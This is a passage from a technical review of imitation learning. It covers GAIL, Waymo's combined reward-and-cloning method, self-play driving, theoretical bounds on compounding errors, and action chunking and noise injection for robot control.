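They conclude that the common benchmarks are in the easy regime and cannot show whether a method prevents compounding errors. This weakens the experimental case for several alternatives to cloning, but not the evidence from driving, which they cite as a domain where compounding errors do occur. In Codevilla and colleagues' study, for example, one camera image could not contain all the information the expert program had access to, so the clone could not reproduce the expert's policy exactly.

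### A reward for resembling the expert

A simulator also lets the learner practise, as long as something scores the result. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) derived the score from the demonstrations. They replaced Abbeel and Ng's fixed list of features with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

The method, known as GAIL, repeats three steps, which *Imitation Learning* (2021) sets out:

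1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator D(s, a) to give a high value to the learner's state–action pairs and a low value to the expert's.
3. Use reinforcement learning to improve the policy, with log D(s, a) as the cost of each step.

Together, the two networks solve

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where E_π averages over the learner's pairs and E_E over the expert's. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how strongly the method encourages variety. In effect, as *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) puts it, the discriminator serves as a "surrogate reward function".

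For a given policy, the best discriminator gives each pair the value

D = p_L / (p_L + p_E),

where p_L and p_E are how often the learner and the expert produce it. A pair that only the learner produces has D = 1 and a cost of zero. One that the expert produces three times as often has D = 0.25 and a cost of −1.39, which is better because the policy minimises cost.

This is how GAIL can teach recovery without new labels. Suppose the car drifts onto the verge, where the expert never drove. Every action there has the same immediate cost of zero. But reinforcement learning minimises the total cost of the run, and steering back soon brings the car to states the expert visited, where the cost falls below zero. The policy therefore learns to steer back, although nobody demonstrated it. Cloning gives the policy no such incentive, because its loss doesn't account for what an action leads to.

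Ho and Ermon derived the method from inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that if any reward function is allowed, learning a reward and then optimising it produces a policy that visits every state–action pair exactly as often as the expert. With a limited number of recordings, most pairs never appear, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly would never visit them. They therefore replaced exact matching with a penalty that increases smoothly with the mismatch.

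They reported that GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physics tasks. Spencer and colleagues question these results, among others, because cloning did better when they repeated the comparison. GAIL can also need many practice runs. On the harder of de Haan and colleagues' control tasks, it took about 1,500 runs to match what their own method achieved in tens of runs, and on their Atari games it never did better than chance.

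GAIL rewards an agent for resembling the demonstrations, which can teach it to return to familiar states but not what to do when it cannot reach any. Once the crate stands in the delivery robot's corridor, for example, every state, including arrival at the goal, differs from all the demonstrated ones. An exact discriminator would give them all the same reward, so the robot would have no reason to go round the crate.

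### Waymo's combined objective

A reward that scores collisions directly still applies in unfamiliar traffic. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined such a reward with cloning at Waymo. Their policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_D[log π(a|s)],

where the first term is the expected discounted reward and the second is the cloning objective, averaged over the recordings D. The weight λ sets the balance. In states like the recorded ones, both terms guide the policy, and elsewhere the reward does most of the work. The method is called BC-SAC, after behavioural cloning and soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. In practice, training alternated eight reward updates with one cloning update.

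The reward covered only safety:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0).

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the second part between −2 and 0. Passing 0.4 metres from another vehicle reduces the reward by 0.6 points. The edge penalty starts one metre inside the road and reaches its maximum of 2 points one metre outside it. The reward did not cover making progress, keeping to a lane or obeying traffic lights, so the policy had to learn these from the recordings.

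The recordings came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments. Lu and colleagues found the difficult segments by training a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in the same situation. They used this predicted difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, which is harder to measure.

They compared BC-SAC with plain cloning, with reinforcement learning alone (SAC), and with MGAIL, a version of GAIL that uses a model of how the car moves. A failure is a collision or leaving the road. All four trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which suited every method best overall:

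| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, hardest 50% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than plain cloning. Over all scenarios, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and covered more distance. As Lu and colleagues had expected, the reward helped most where the recordings were least informative.

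Results from training on less data support the same conclusion. When the methods trained on only the hardest 1% of segments instead of the full dataset, plain cloning's failure rate over all scenarios rose from 4.35% to 6.85%, while BC-SAC's rose only from 3.35% to 3.38%.

Part of BC-SAC's advantage may come from driving more slowly, since a car that covers less ground in ten seconds has fewer chances to hit something. Slow driving cannot explain all of it, because SAC drove even more slowly and failed more often. SAC, which learned without demonstrations, also swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one case it slowed down in a junction and another car hit it from behind. Adding a small reward for progress to BC-SAC made it drive farther without much loss of safety.

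Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 BC-SAC failures and 40 MGAIL failures by cause. BC-SAC clipped other objects 8 times and left the road twice, compared with 16 and 8 times for MGAIL. But 7 of BC-SAC's failures were collisions after it moved into another lane, and none of MGAIL's were. The reward had no term for lanes, and evidently the cloning objective did not fully make up for this.

In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, and 6 of MGAIL's, a different vehicle ran into the car. The other traffic in the simulator replayed its recorded movements and could not brake, even if the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Some of these collisions would probably not happen with real drivers, so the failure rates may make BC-SAC look worse than it is. These collisions also show that a policy can practise recoveries properly only if the simulated traffic responds to them.

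### Self-play

In self-play, the policy being trained controls every vehicle in the simulator, so the traffic around each vehicle responds to what it does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a driver without human driving data. Its simulator, Gigaflow, represents traffic as vehicles and lanes instead of camera images, which makes it fast enough for training on a very large scale. Early in training, the policy encounters many mistakes that no careful driver would demonstrate, and the traffic improves as the policy does.

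The resulting policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres for each time it collided or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). The other vehicles in that evaluation ran the same policy, so the figure does not measure how safely it would drive among people. Gigaflow's developers also tested the policy in other simulators, including nuPlan, which is based on recorded city traffic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that it scored 93.8 on nuPlan. CaRL's own policy, which also learned from a reward, scored 93.1 with about a billion training samples, a thousandth as many as Gigaflow's.

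Copies of one policy can settle on habits that work well among themselves but surprise human drivers. For example, two cars heading for the same gap will manage only if they share a rule about who goes first. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for human-like driving during self-play, supplied by a large model trained on recorded traffic. GAIL also rewards resemblance to demonstrations, but in *SPACeR* this reward supplements others.

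A much smaller amount of human driving can also help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared self-play policies trained with no human driving, 30 minutes, and 3 hours. With 10 training maps, and traffic that followed a rule-based driver model, 30 minutes of human driving reduced at-fault collisions from 42.8% to 33.1%. With 100 maps, it reduced them from 28.9% to 16.8%. Three hours helped less, reducing them to 37.3% and 21.8% respectively.

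Practising on more maps reduced collisions more than adding a few demonstrations on a handful of maps. Without any human driving data, the collision rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. However, the main reason for adding human data is to make the car's behaviour predictable to other drivers, which collision rates do not measure.

Developers in 2026 disagree about whether to use demonstrations. *TerraZero* (2026) trains its driving policy without them, although it takes its road layouts from datasets of real driving, including about 262,000 scenarios from four cities in nuPlan. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* comes from researchers who hope to use self-play for a car in Tartu, Estonia. Their policies have not matched Gigaflow's results, and the researchers have been examining which traffic rules the policies learn and where they depart from human driving.

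## 2020 to 2026: when copying discrete actions does not compound

The εT² theorem takes the learner's error rate ε as given, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations a longer task needs. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, answered this for tasks with a finite number of states and found that the T² dependence remained. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that it disappears under conditions closer to those of many modern systems.

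### A table of states

Rajaraman and colleagues considered a task with |S| states, a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and an expert who may follow a different rule at every step. Knowing the expert's action in a state at step 3 therefore doesn't help predict the expert's action in the same state at step 4. The clone copies the expert wherever it has a recorded action for that state and step, and acts arbitrarily everywhere else.

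Suppose the expert reaches a certain state at step t with probability p. The clone can err there only if the state is missing from step t of all N demonstrations, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the error rate, and this is never more than about 0.37/N, whatever p is. Adding up the states gives an error rate of order |S|/N, and the εT² theorem turns this into

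gap ≲ |S|T²/N,

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method does better in the worst case, even if it may query the expert during N runs of its own. In a state that no run has visited, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads, and in the worst-case environment the errors from its guesses compound. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example showed how much a learner with a given error rate can lose, but it could not establish this limit, because cloning matches the expert exactly on that task after one demonstration. DAgger's linear guarantee still holds because it assumes that the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss, which is not true in the worst case.

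Knowing how the environment works helps even in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues' method MIMIC-MD is given the exact transition probabilities. It copies the expert in recorded states, and in other states it chooses actions that make its runs statistically similar to the demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, its gap is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/N. With 20 states, 100 steps and a tolerated gap of 10, cloning needs 20,000 demonstrations and MIMIC-MD needs 2,000, ignoring constants. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests that a learner without the transition probabilities can also need fewer demonstrations if it practises in the environment, provided the set of possible rewards is limited.

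### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues replaced the table with a policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from. A neural network's class, for example, contains one policy for every setting of its weights. They assumed realisability, meaning that the class contains the expert's own policy, and for simplicity they took the class to be finite. K is the natural logarithm of the number of policies in the class, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn.

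The older analysis worked with the average error per step. After N demonstrations, this error is at most of order K/N, and longer demonstrations don't necessarily reduce it. The argument behind the εT² theorem, with R as the most that one run can lose, then gives

gap ≲ RTK/N.

When each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows with T².

Foster and colleagues instead bounded ρ, the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole run. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the argument has three steps:

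1. In a run without any disagreement, the learner earns what the expert earns. In any other run it loses at most R. The gap is therefore at most Rρ.
2. The value of ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. A value measured on the expert's runs therefore already applies to the learner's own runs, with no extra factor for covariate shift.
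3. Training on N demonstrations brings ρ down to order K/N, whatever the length of the task.

The third step is easiest to see if every policy in the class is deterministic and training finds one that matches all the demonstrations. A policy that deviates somewhere in at least a fraction ρ of runs matches N independent demonstrations with probability at most (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN). The class contains e^K policies, so the chance that at least one such policy matches them all is at most e^(K − ρN). This becomes small once ρ is somewhat larger than K/N. The bound does not depend on the run length T, because each demonstration checks the policy over a whole run.

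The logarithmic loss extends this to policies that assign probabilities to actions. The probability of a recorded run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the choice of policy affects only the action probabilities. Minimising the summed loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. Standard theorems about this procedure, known as maximum likelihood, limit how far the learner's distribution over whole runs can be from the expert's. With the constants included, the result is

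gap ≤ 8R(K + log(2/δ))/N,

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a task has 100 steps that each earn a reward of up to 1, the policy class has K = 20 (about 485 million policies), and the tolerated gap is 10. Ignoring constants, the old bound requires 100 × 100 × 20 / 10 = 20,000 demonstrations, and the new one requires 100 × 20 / 10 = 200. With the constants and δ = 5%, the new bound requires about 1,900.

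The 2010 theorem remains true, but it covers learners that this training would rule out. The car that errs at 1% of its steps would deviate at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. It would fail to fully match most of the demonstrations, while another policy in the class matches all of them.

The choice of training loss matters when training is imperfect. Counting wrong actions gives the same guarantee if the policy class is deterministic and training finds an exact match. If training stops at an error rate of ε per step, the reward lost can reach the order of RTε. If training uses the log loss summed over a run and ends ε above its minimum, the extra reward lost is only of order Rε.

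### One rule or a hundred

K need not stay fixed as the task gets longer. If every step has its own rule, the class contains every combination of rules, and its logarithm is T times the logarithm K₁ of the number of rules available at one step. The bounds for a deterministic expert are then:

| Reward | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: the whole run earns at most R | RK/N | RTK₁/N |
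| Dense: each step earns up to 1 | TK/N | T²K₁/N |

With K₁ = 20 and a separate rule for each of 100 steps, the number of demonstrations in the example returns to 20,000. Rajaraman and colleagues study this setting, so the two results agree.

Interaction can help a great deal when each step has its own rule. A version of DAgger with the log loss then has a gap of order μTK₁/N, where μ is the recoverability, so with μ = 1 it needs only 200 runs. When all steps share one rule, its bound is μTK/N, which for μ = 1 is no better than cloning's. Most practical systems share a rule in this way, because they apply the same network at every step.

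Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the class, no method can reduce the gap below order T/N under dense rewards, even with μ = 1 and an expert to query. To see why, suppose one run in N starts in a rare state that lasts until the end, and the two candidate experts differ only there. There is a 37% chance that N runs never include this state. The learner must then guess, and a wrong guess loses 1 unit of reward at every step whenever the state occurs. Querying the expert does not help, because the learner cannot make the state appear.

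### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested these predictions with neural networks as experts. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert and started from new random weights, so the policy class contained the expert. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most about 1 per run at any horizon. A constant gap between expert and imitator on this scale corresponds to a gap that grows linearly with the horizon under dense rewards.

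They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in the simulated walker Walker2d and in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with nine actions. As the horizon grew, the gap hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more labelled states. With the log loss, the loss on held-out Walker2d demonstrations also predicted reward well. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but earned quite different rewards.

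In the text-generation task, a small language model received the start of a string of round, square and curly brackets and had to close them all in the right order using exactly T more symbols. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the gap did grow with T. Foster and colleagues attribute this to an increase in K, since longer strings require a more complex policy. A rough measure of complexity, computed from the expert's weights, did increase with T. Both trends were milder in a simple driving game.

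These results support the theorem where its assumptions hold. Walker2d is an easy test, though, since Spencer and colleagues had already found that simple clones come close to the expert there. The bracket task suggests that "independent of the horizon" is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because many long tasks also need a more complex policy.

### When the expert varies

The quadratic term can return if the expert acts at random. Suppose an expert turns left or right at the first step with equal probability. Turning left earns 1 at every later step, and turning right earns nothing. A clone has to estimate the probability of turning left, and after N demonstrations its estimate is typically off by about 0.5/√N. The clone's expected reward then differs from the expert's by about 0.5T/√N over T steps. Keeping the difference to 1 takes 2,500 demonstrations for 100 steps and 10,000 for 200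 steps. Querying the expert only produces more samples of the same choice.

Foster and colleagues' general bound, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

gap ≲ √(σ²K/N) + RK/N,

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected reward, summed over the run. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never more than R². Under dense rewards it can therefore reach T², and they proved that no method, interactive or not, avoids this in general. If no single choice changes the expected reward by more than a fixed amount, however, σ² grows only in proportion to T, and so does the number of demonstrations.

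### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues also give examples where querying the expert helps. In one, the expert's first action follows an intricate random pattern and the second corrects for whatever the first did. Cloning has to learn the pattern, which may take arbitrarily many demonstrations. DAgger can act badly at the first step and learn the simple correction from a few queries. In another, one state reveals which of two experts the learner is copying, but neither expert ever goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state needs only a few runs, whereas cloning and DAgger never find it. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

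A more practical advantage appears when the cost of labels depends on the number of states rather than runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* analyses STAGGER, which runs the current policy, picks one visited state at random, asks the expert for the right action there and updates the policy immediately. For a deterministic expert in the class, its gap is of order μTK/n after n labelled states. In the running example with μ = 1, that means 200 labelled states, compared with 200 whole demonstrations for cloning, which contain 20,000 states. The bound for STAGGER is therefore better as long as an interactive label costs less than 100 times as much as a recorded one, or R/μ times as much in general.

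Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated robots in runs of 1,000 steps. On several of them, STAGGER matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks.

They also show how demonstrations and queries can complement each other. In their example, an expert drives along a cliff edge and occasionally moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong turn leads to a rest area the expert never visits. A clone that strays into the rest area gets stuck. STAGGER on its own keeps falling off the cliff before learning much. A learner that starts with enough demonstrations to handle the cliff edge can reach the rest area safely, ask once how to leave it, and match the expert.

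### When the class does not contain the expert

Realisability often fails in practice, for example when the expert has more information than the clone, as in Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiments. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that error can then grow with the horizon again, even with unlimited demonstrations.

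The log loss is part of the problem, because it can become very large in a few runs. For example, suppose a class contains two policies for a task of 100 steps. Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the remaining run it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is 100 × 6.91 / 1,000 = 0.69 per run. Policy B copies the expert perfectly except at one step of every run, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.51. Its average loss is 0.67 per run. Training therefore selects B, which deviates from the expert in 49% of runs, over A, which deviates in about 0.1%.

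Rohatgi and colleagues used the squared Hellinger distance, which also appears in the proof for the realisable case, to compare the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs. If the best policy in the class is ε² from the expert by this measure, cloning may return one whose distance is of order ε²T. The gap in reward is at most R times the square root of the distance. With R = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy loses at most 1 point, but over 100 steps the clone may lose about 10.

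A different estimator avoids the growth. It compares each policy with every rival by the probability they give to whole runs, and limits how much any one run can count. This keeps the distance within a constant factor of the best possible, but the search is impractical for large policy classes. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that any method that adds up losses step by step has a factor of order T in the worst case. The proof covers some interactive methods, including forward training. However, the best policy's distance from the expert in that worst case is only 2^(−T), and they leave finding a stronger example as an open problem.

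### Noisy experts and misleading states

Even with the right class, the demonstrations may contain mistakes that the learner should not copy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, and compare the learner with the noise-free expert. Adam Block co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one that its title answers.

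In text, the state includes every earlier word, so one noisy word takes the rest of the run off the clean path. With η = 5%, about one run in 170 stays clean for 100 steps, and one in 28,500 for 200 steps. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed can therefore grow exponentially with T, even if the learner knows the noise distribution. A learner that produces its own runs can stay on the clean path and query the noisy expert at every state. The number of runs it needs then grows no faster than T².

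They tested this with on-policy distillation, in which a student language model writes answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal for each word. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with noise in 20% of the teacher's actions. The other was solving school maths problems, with the teacher's word choices made far more random than usual. On-policy training clearly beat cloning when the teachers were noisy, and the two did about equally well when the teachers were clean. The noise was artificial and heavy, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but do not show how often it matters with ordinary teachers.

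Training on the learner's own states can also mislead if no policy in the learner's class matches the teacher. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, give a two-step example with a good policy and a bad one. The bad policy often visits a state that the good policy almost never reaches but would act badly in. If training starts with the bad policy, the good policy has a higher DAgger-style loss on the visited states, so every later round keeps the bad one. Their corrected method gives less weight to states that the policy under evaluation would rarely reach. They also prove that training on the teacher's runs can give an equally good guarantee if the learner sees the teacher's probabilities for all actions in each state. If the learner sees only the probability of the action taken, its own runs can be much less informative than the teacher's, because they may never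 include the actions the teacher prefers.

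## 2023 to 2026: why copying continuous robot movements can still fail

Foster and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if the learner completes most runs without deviating from the expert. A robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, such as target positions. A learned policy almost never matches the expert's numbers exactly, so it deviates in practically every run, and the guarantee no longer usefully limits how much worse it can perform than the expert.

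*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a state between 0 and 1 and an expert whose action changes no faster than the state. From N recorded state-action pairs, a learner can predict the action in a new state to within about 1/N, but in the worst case it has no chance of matching that action exactly. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the robot would then carry out the rounded actions, and the rounding error can grow during the run like any other error.

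### Stability with and without a controller

Whether a small error grows depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond to it. Control engineers call a system stable if disturbances die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this property. Take two copies of a system that start in slightly different states and receive slightly different actions. The system is stable if there are constants M ≥ 1 and κ < 1 such that, after t steps,

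distance between states ≤ Mκᵗ · (initial distance) + M Σ κᵗ⁻ᵏ · (difference between the actions at step k).

With M = 1 and κ = 0.9, a starting difference of 1 centimetre shrinks to 0.35 centimetres in ten steps. An action error of constant size e moves the system at most 10e off course, however long the run.

A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions follow a fixed script, as with a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. It is closed-loop stable if this holds while a controller reacts to the state, as when a person balances a broomstick on one hand. The same system can be stable with one controller and unstable with another.

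If the system is stable under the learner's own policy, errors compound only to a limited extent. Suppose the cost of a step changes no faster than the state and action, and the learner's action changes by at most L times the change in state. The learner's extra cost is then at most M(2 + L)/(1 − κ) times its total action error on the expert's runs. With M = 1, κ = 0.9 and L = 1, that factor is 30, whatever the length of the task. But demonstrations only show the system under the expert's control, so the learner may be able to infer little from them about whether the system would be stable under its own policy.

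### Two systems that look the same

Simchowitz and colleagues built their proof around two systems that a learner cannot tell apart. In both, the state is a pair (x, y) and the action is a pair (u, v). The numbers below use one choice of their free parameter.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
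| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems settle at zero if nobody acts, and each expert makes its own system settle faster, bringing x to zero in one step. Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, and in both systems the next state is (0, 0.2y). The recordings are identical, so they do not show how either expert would respond if x were not zero.

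Close to zero, any smooth deterministic policy that matches these recordings is approximately u = ax − 0.6y for some number a. This gives

next x = (1.4 + a)x in System 1, and next x = (a − 0.9)x in System 2.

An error in x dies out in System 1 only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in System 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the error still grows by 15% per step in both systems. It reaches about 1,100 times its original size after 50 steps and about 1.2 million times after 100.

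System 1 settles when left alone, but the copied action −0.6y makes it unstable. Without any action, a positive x lowers y, and the lower y then pulls x back. The copied action cancels that pull. The expert can cancel it without making the system unstable because the expert also corrects x directly, but this correction never appears in the recordings.

For errors to grow, x must first move away from zero. In the full construction, half of the runs start in another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state. With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner's estimate of this function has a small error ε, which causes that move at the next step.

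The resulting theorem covers any learning algorithm that returns a smooth policy without memory, provided that any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Some algorithm can keep the error on the expert's states down to order ε. But for each algorithm there is a system, stable both on its own and under its expert, where the error in operation is at least of order

min(1.05ᵀ ε, c),

where c is a ceiling that is lower for policies that change more sharply. Below this ceiling, lengthening a task from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the bound by about 130. The εT² limit for discrete actions would only quadruple.

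The theorem also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward using only a fixed set of recordings. The cost function is the same for every system in the construction, so it doesn't show how a particular system responds when x is not zero. A learner given the exact cost function can still fail because it lacks that information. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem unless the learner can practise in the environment.

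A second theorem concerns systems that are stable only under the expert's control. In the worst case, any policy's error can double at every step, even if the policy uses memory or elaborate randomness. The number of state variables in the construction grows only with the logarithm of the task length T.

### What escapes the lower bound

A learner that knows how the system responds can restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system, although finding such a policy may take a lot of computation. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that varied demonstrations can also be enough to keep errors from growing exponentially. Plain cloning achieves this if the expert is smooth and stabilising and its states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line. In the example, runs that started with x slightly off zero would show which expert was acting.

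More complex policies can also avoid the failure described in the first theorem. In a simpler system, the next x is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy with memory can try one action, see what happens, and then cancel the motion exactly. A policy that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two must be right. Choosing between them by coin toss at every step also works in most runs, though in a few the error becomes very large first. These examples aren't practical controllers, but they show that copying a simple expert can require a more complicated policy than the expert's own.

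Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on a system from their proof. As training went on, a plain clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than every trained policy because the system settles by itself. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise from random numbers in stages, did better than the plain clone, and improved further when it carried out four or eight actions between observations. The test confirms the mechanism on a system designed to produce it, but doesn't show how often real robots meet such conditions.

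Feedback between policy and system can also amplify noise from training. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* that small updates based on random batches of examples could make a cloned policy's reward swing sharply while barely changing its loss. Averaging the network's weights over many updates steadied the reward. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can also affect how a policy performs when it runs.

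### Action chunking

Robot developers had adopted one of these remedies, action chunking, before the theory appeared. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it observes the scene again. Two systems from 2023 made the practice popular: ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which controlled a pair of low-cost arms, and Diffusion Policy. Some robots now act for half a second to a second between observations.

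Developers have given several reasons for chunking. It reduces the number of decisions in a run, makes the motion smoother, and keeps the robot moving while the network computes. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, added a reason based on stability. (Pfrommer and Simchowitz worked on both this paper and the lower bound.)

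While a chunk runs, the policy does not react to the state, so its errors cannot feed back into the system. If the system is open-loop stable, deviations shrink during that time. As a rough illustration, suppose that a new decision can make a deviation five times as large, and that stability then removes 20% of it at each step. After seven steps the deviation is 5 × 0.8⁷ = 1.05 times its original size, and after eight steps it is 0.84 times. Chunks of eight or more actions therefore make errors shrink from one decision to the next. If a decision could make the deviation 50 times as large, chunks of 18 would be enough, because the required length grows only logarithmically with this factor.

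Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the total squared error over a run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's runs, and that the constant does not depend on T. The theorem assumes that each chunk matches what a stabilising controller would do in some simulated system, though the simulation need not be accurate. Ordinary training does not guarantee this match, and they suggest future work on enforcing it explicitly.

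The theorem also assumes open-loop stability, which many robot arms get from a fast low-level controller. The policy chooses where the hand should go, and the low-level controller corrects small disturbances on the way. A running robot whose policy controls the joints directly may have no controller to make these corrections.

The experiments fit this distinction. On a precise simulated tool-hanging task, policies were trained on 100 runs by a deterministic expert program. The policies received the full state, so hidden information could not explain the results. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting a long sequence and using only its first action did not bring the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, chunking severely hurt performance.

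### Noise in the demonstrations

For systems that are not open-loop stable, the second lower bound means that different data are needed. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple way of collecting them:

1. Record some of the expert's runs as usual.
2. In the other runs, add random noise of a fixed size σ to each action before the robot carries it out.
3. Label every state with the action the expert intended, without the noise.
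4. Train one policy on both sets of runs.

Unlike DART, this method fixes the noise in advance, and the learner does not act until training is over.

If half the runs are noisy, the total squared error in operation is at most of order T/σ² times the squared training error, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. The system only has to be stable when the expert controls it, but the expert, the learner and the system must all respond smoothly.

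The noise works because it enters the system through the actions, as the learner's errors do. It moves the system furthest in the directions where errors grow most, so the recordings contain the most corrections there. They contain little data in directions the noise barely affects, but the learner's errors barely grow in those directions either. This partly answers the objection that random noise is a poor substitute for systematic mistakes. Near the expert's path, the training data must include corrections in the right directions, but it need not include the learner's particular mistakes. The theorem's guarantee does not extend further away, where the robot might meet a crate in its corridor.

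The ordinary runs are needed too, because with noisy runs alone the recorded states differ slightly from those the expert would normally visit. Zhang and colleagues proved that this difference can leave an error that more data will not remove. Mixing the two kinds of run avoids the problem and allows larger noise.

On HalfCheetah, cloning performed about as well as DAgger and DART when the noise was large enough. Using the intended actions as labels improved performance even when the noise shifted each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, but using the noisy actions as labels failed badly. On a simulated humanoid, fixed noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART, whose data sometimes came from poor policies or badly shaped noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, near-optimal imitation does not require repeated interaction. They leave open how much repeated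 interaction could help in practice, and warn that equal noise in all directions may not suit very dexterous tasks.

### Experts who remember

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunking helps mainly by compensating for policies' short memory. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera images, while human demonstrators remember what they have just done. A person may pause for a second before grasping an object. During the pause, a policy given two images cannot distinguish a brief wait from a ten-second one, so it may go on waiting. With a chunk, it commits to the rest of the pause and the grasp at once.

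They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. Their diffusion policies saw two images and predicted 15 actions, of which they carried out between 1 and 15. The demonstrations came from three experts:

- a person operating the robot remotely;
- a program whose actions depended only on the current and previous states;
- the same program with hidden behaviour added, such as secret offsets to its path, pauses of up to 16 steps, and up to three extra rounds of alignment.

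Policies trained on the person's demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length. Those trained on the plain program did best with single actions, and their success mostly fell as the chunks grew longer. Adding the hidden behaviour to the program made intermediate chunks best again. The comparison between the two versions of the program is the most informative, because a program and a person differ in many ways besides memory. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human and scripted experts.

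The failures also fit the explanation. With short chunks, some robots repeatedly aligned the table leg without inserting it. In a kitchen task, one moved towards a light switch and then changed course towards a nearby knob.

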